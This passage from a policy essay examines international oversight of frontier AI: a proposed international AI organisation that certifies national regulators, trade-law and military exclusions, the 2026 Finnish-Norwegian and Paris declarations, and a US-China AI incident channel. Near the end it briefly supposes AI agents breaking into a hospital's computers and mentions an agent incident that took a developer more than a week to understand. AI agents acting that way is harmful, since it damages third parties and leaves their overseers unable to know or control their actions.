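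Writing the standards raises a similar problem, since the IAIO may need to know about the latest technical advances to set sensible thresholds. Trager and colleagues point to steps the IAEA took after inspectors learned of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency let only a few staff see intelligence from member states, made those staff sign confidentiality agreements and allowed private briefings for its director general. A state could also recommend an AI standard without explaining the technical reasons. Trager and colleagues admit that this would persuade fewer countries, and that some states would still withhold useful information.

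It is also unclear whether the science is ready for international standards. In 2023, Trager and colleagues gave 10^24 operations as an example of a threshold, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. They expected such numbers to need regular revision. They also recommended agreeing on the organisation's structure separately from the standards, within six months of a global summit.

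That order makes sense, provided the first certificates are not overstated. The IAIO could begin by certifying only that a regulator has qualified staff, legal powers and access to developers' models. Importing countries would need to understand that such a certificate does not mean the regulator's tests are good enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Trade law and military AI

Trager and colleagues argue that the trade bans would probably be legal. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, unless they are a disguised way of favouring domestic companies. The rules on technical barriers also rely heavily on international standards, which the IAIO would supply.

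A restriction may still have to pass a "necessity test", which depends on how important the goal is, how much the restriction contributes to it, how badly it disrupts trade and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think controls would probably pass if they reduced the risks effectively. That seems plausible for a ban on a powerful model from a country without proper oversight. It is less convincing for a ban on refrigerators whose designers once used such a model, because the ban would do little for safety and governments could restrict the model itself.

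The IAIO would not cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues give two main reasons. First, private companies do most frontier research. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with an estimated $3 billion from the US government. Second, they don't want arms control, which is slow and often fails, to delay civilian rules. They expect some of the benefits to reach military systems anyway, because armed forces use civilian technology and may come to follow civilian standards.

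A government could exploit the exclusion by placing a commercial project under its defence ministry. The IAIO could make this harder by applying the rules to any model that a company developed for civilian use, even if the military later adopted it. It could also ask each regulator how many projects the government had exempted. But states would probably refuse to describe the most sensitive ones, so a certificate could provide little assurance about some of a country's most dangerous systems.

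### The Call for Control and the Paris declaration

In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal that moved closer to the idea of an international supervisor. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) says that companies should adopt mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The appeal also calls on UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

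The 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Estonia's prime minister also signed, although his country was late to set up its own AI supervision.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the appeal, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it, but it is not binding and does not set the capability thresholds. The phrase "enable verification" could mean anything from sharing test methods to inspecting a data centre. The text does not specify whether the institution would check developers, national regulators or both.

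France organised a second appeal on 9 November, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the signatories announced by the Canadian prime minister's office: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil society organisations. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an early supporter, but Japan is not on the Canadian list.

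The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the six that signed.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the commitments, relying on a statement from the French presidency. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, to disclose known risks and to have a way of shutting the models down. The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluations, drawing on an existing international network for AI measurement and evaluation. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared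 public repository. Governments plan to open secure channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories will study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation.

The repository could become a modest check on the evaluators themselves. If evaluators in two countries tested the same model and published their results in the same format, outsiders could see when one had missed something the other had found. This would depend on what the evaluators withheld as sensitive, and somebody would have to investigate the differences.

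The Paris commitments include no audits of national regulators. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the French statement gave no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. Participants also differed over how similar national systems should be. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Jurisdictional certification can accommodate different approaches only if governments agree on a minimum standard that all must meet.

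British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to make AI a leading subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. To set up a system of international audits, governments would still have to give somebody the right to see regulators' files, agree on how to grade the regulators and decide what happens to a state that fails.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to begin talks between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After they met again in September, both governments announced a formal dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it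 AI.

The White House did not say when the US-China communication channel for AI incidents would open, what kind of incident would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

In November, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In early December, it was still unclear whether the round of talks planned for November had taken place. Neither government had announced a threshold for reporting incidents or any right to check the other's claims.

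A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing suspected a deliberate attack. But Washington could only explain the incident if it knew about it. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such national law. Even with one, a company could not report an incident until it knew what its agents had done, which took OpenAI more than a week in July.
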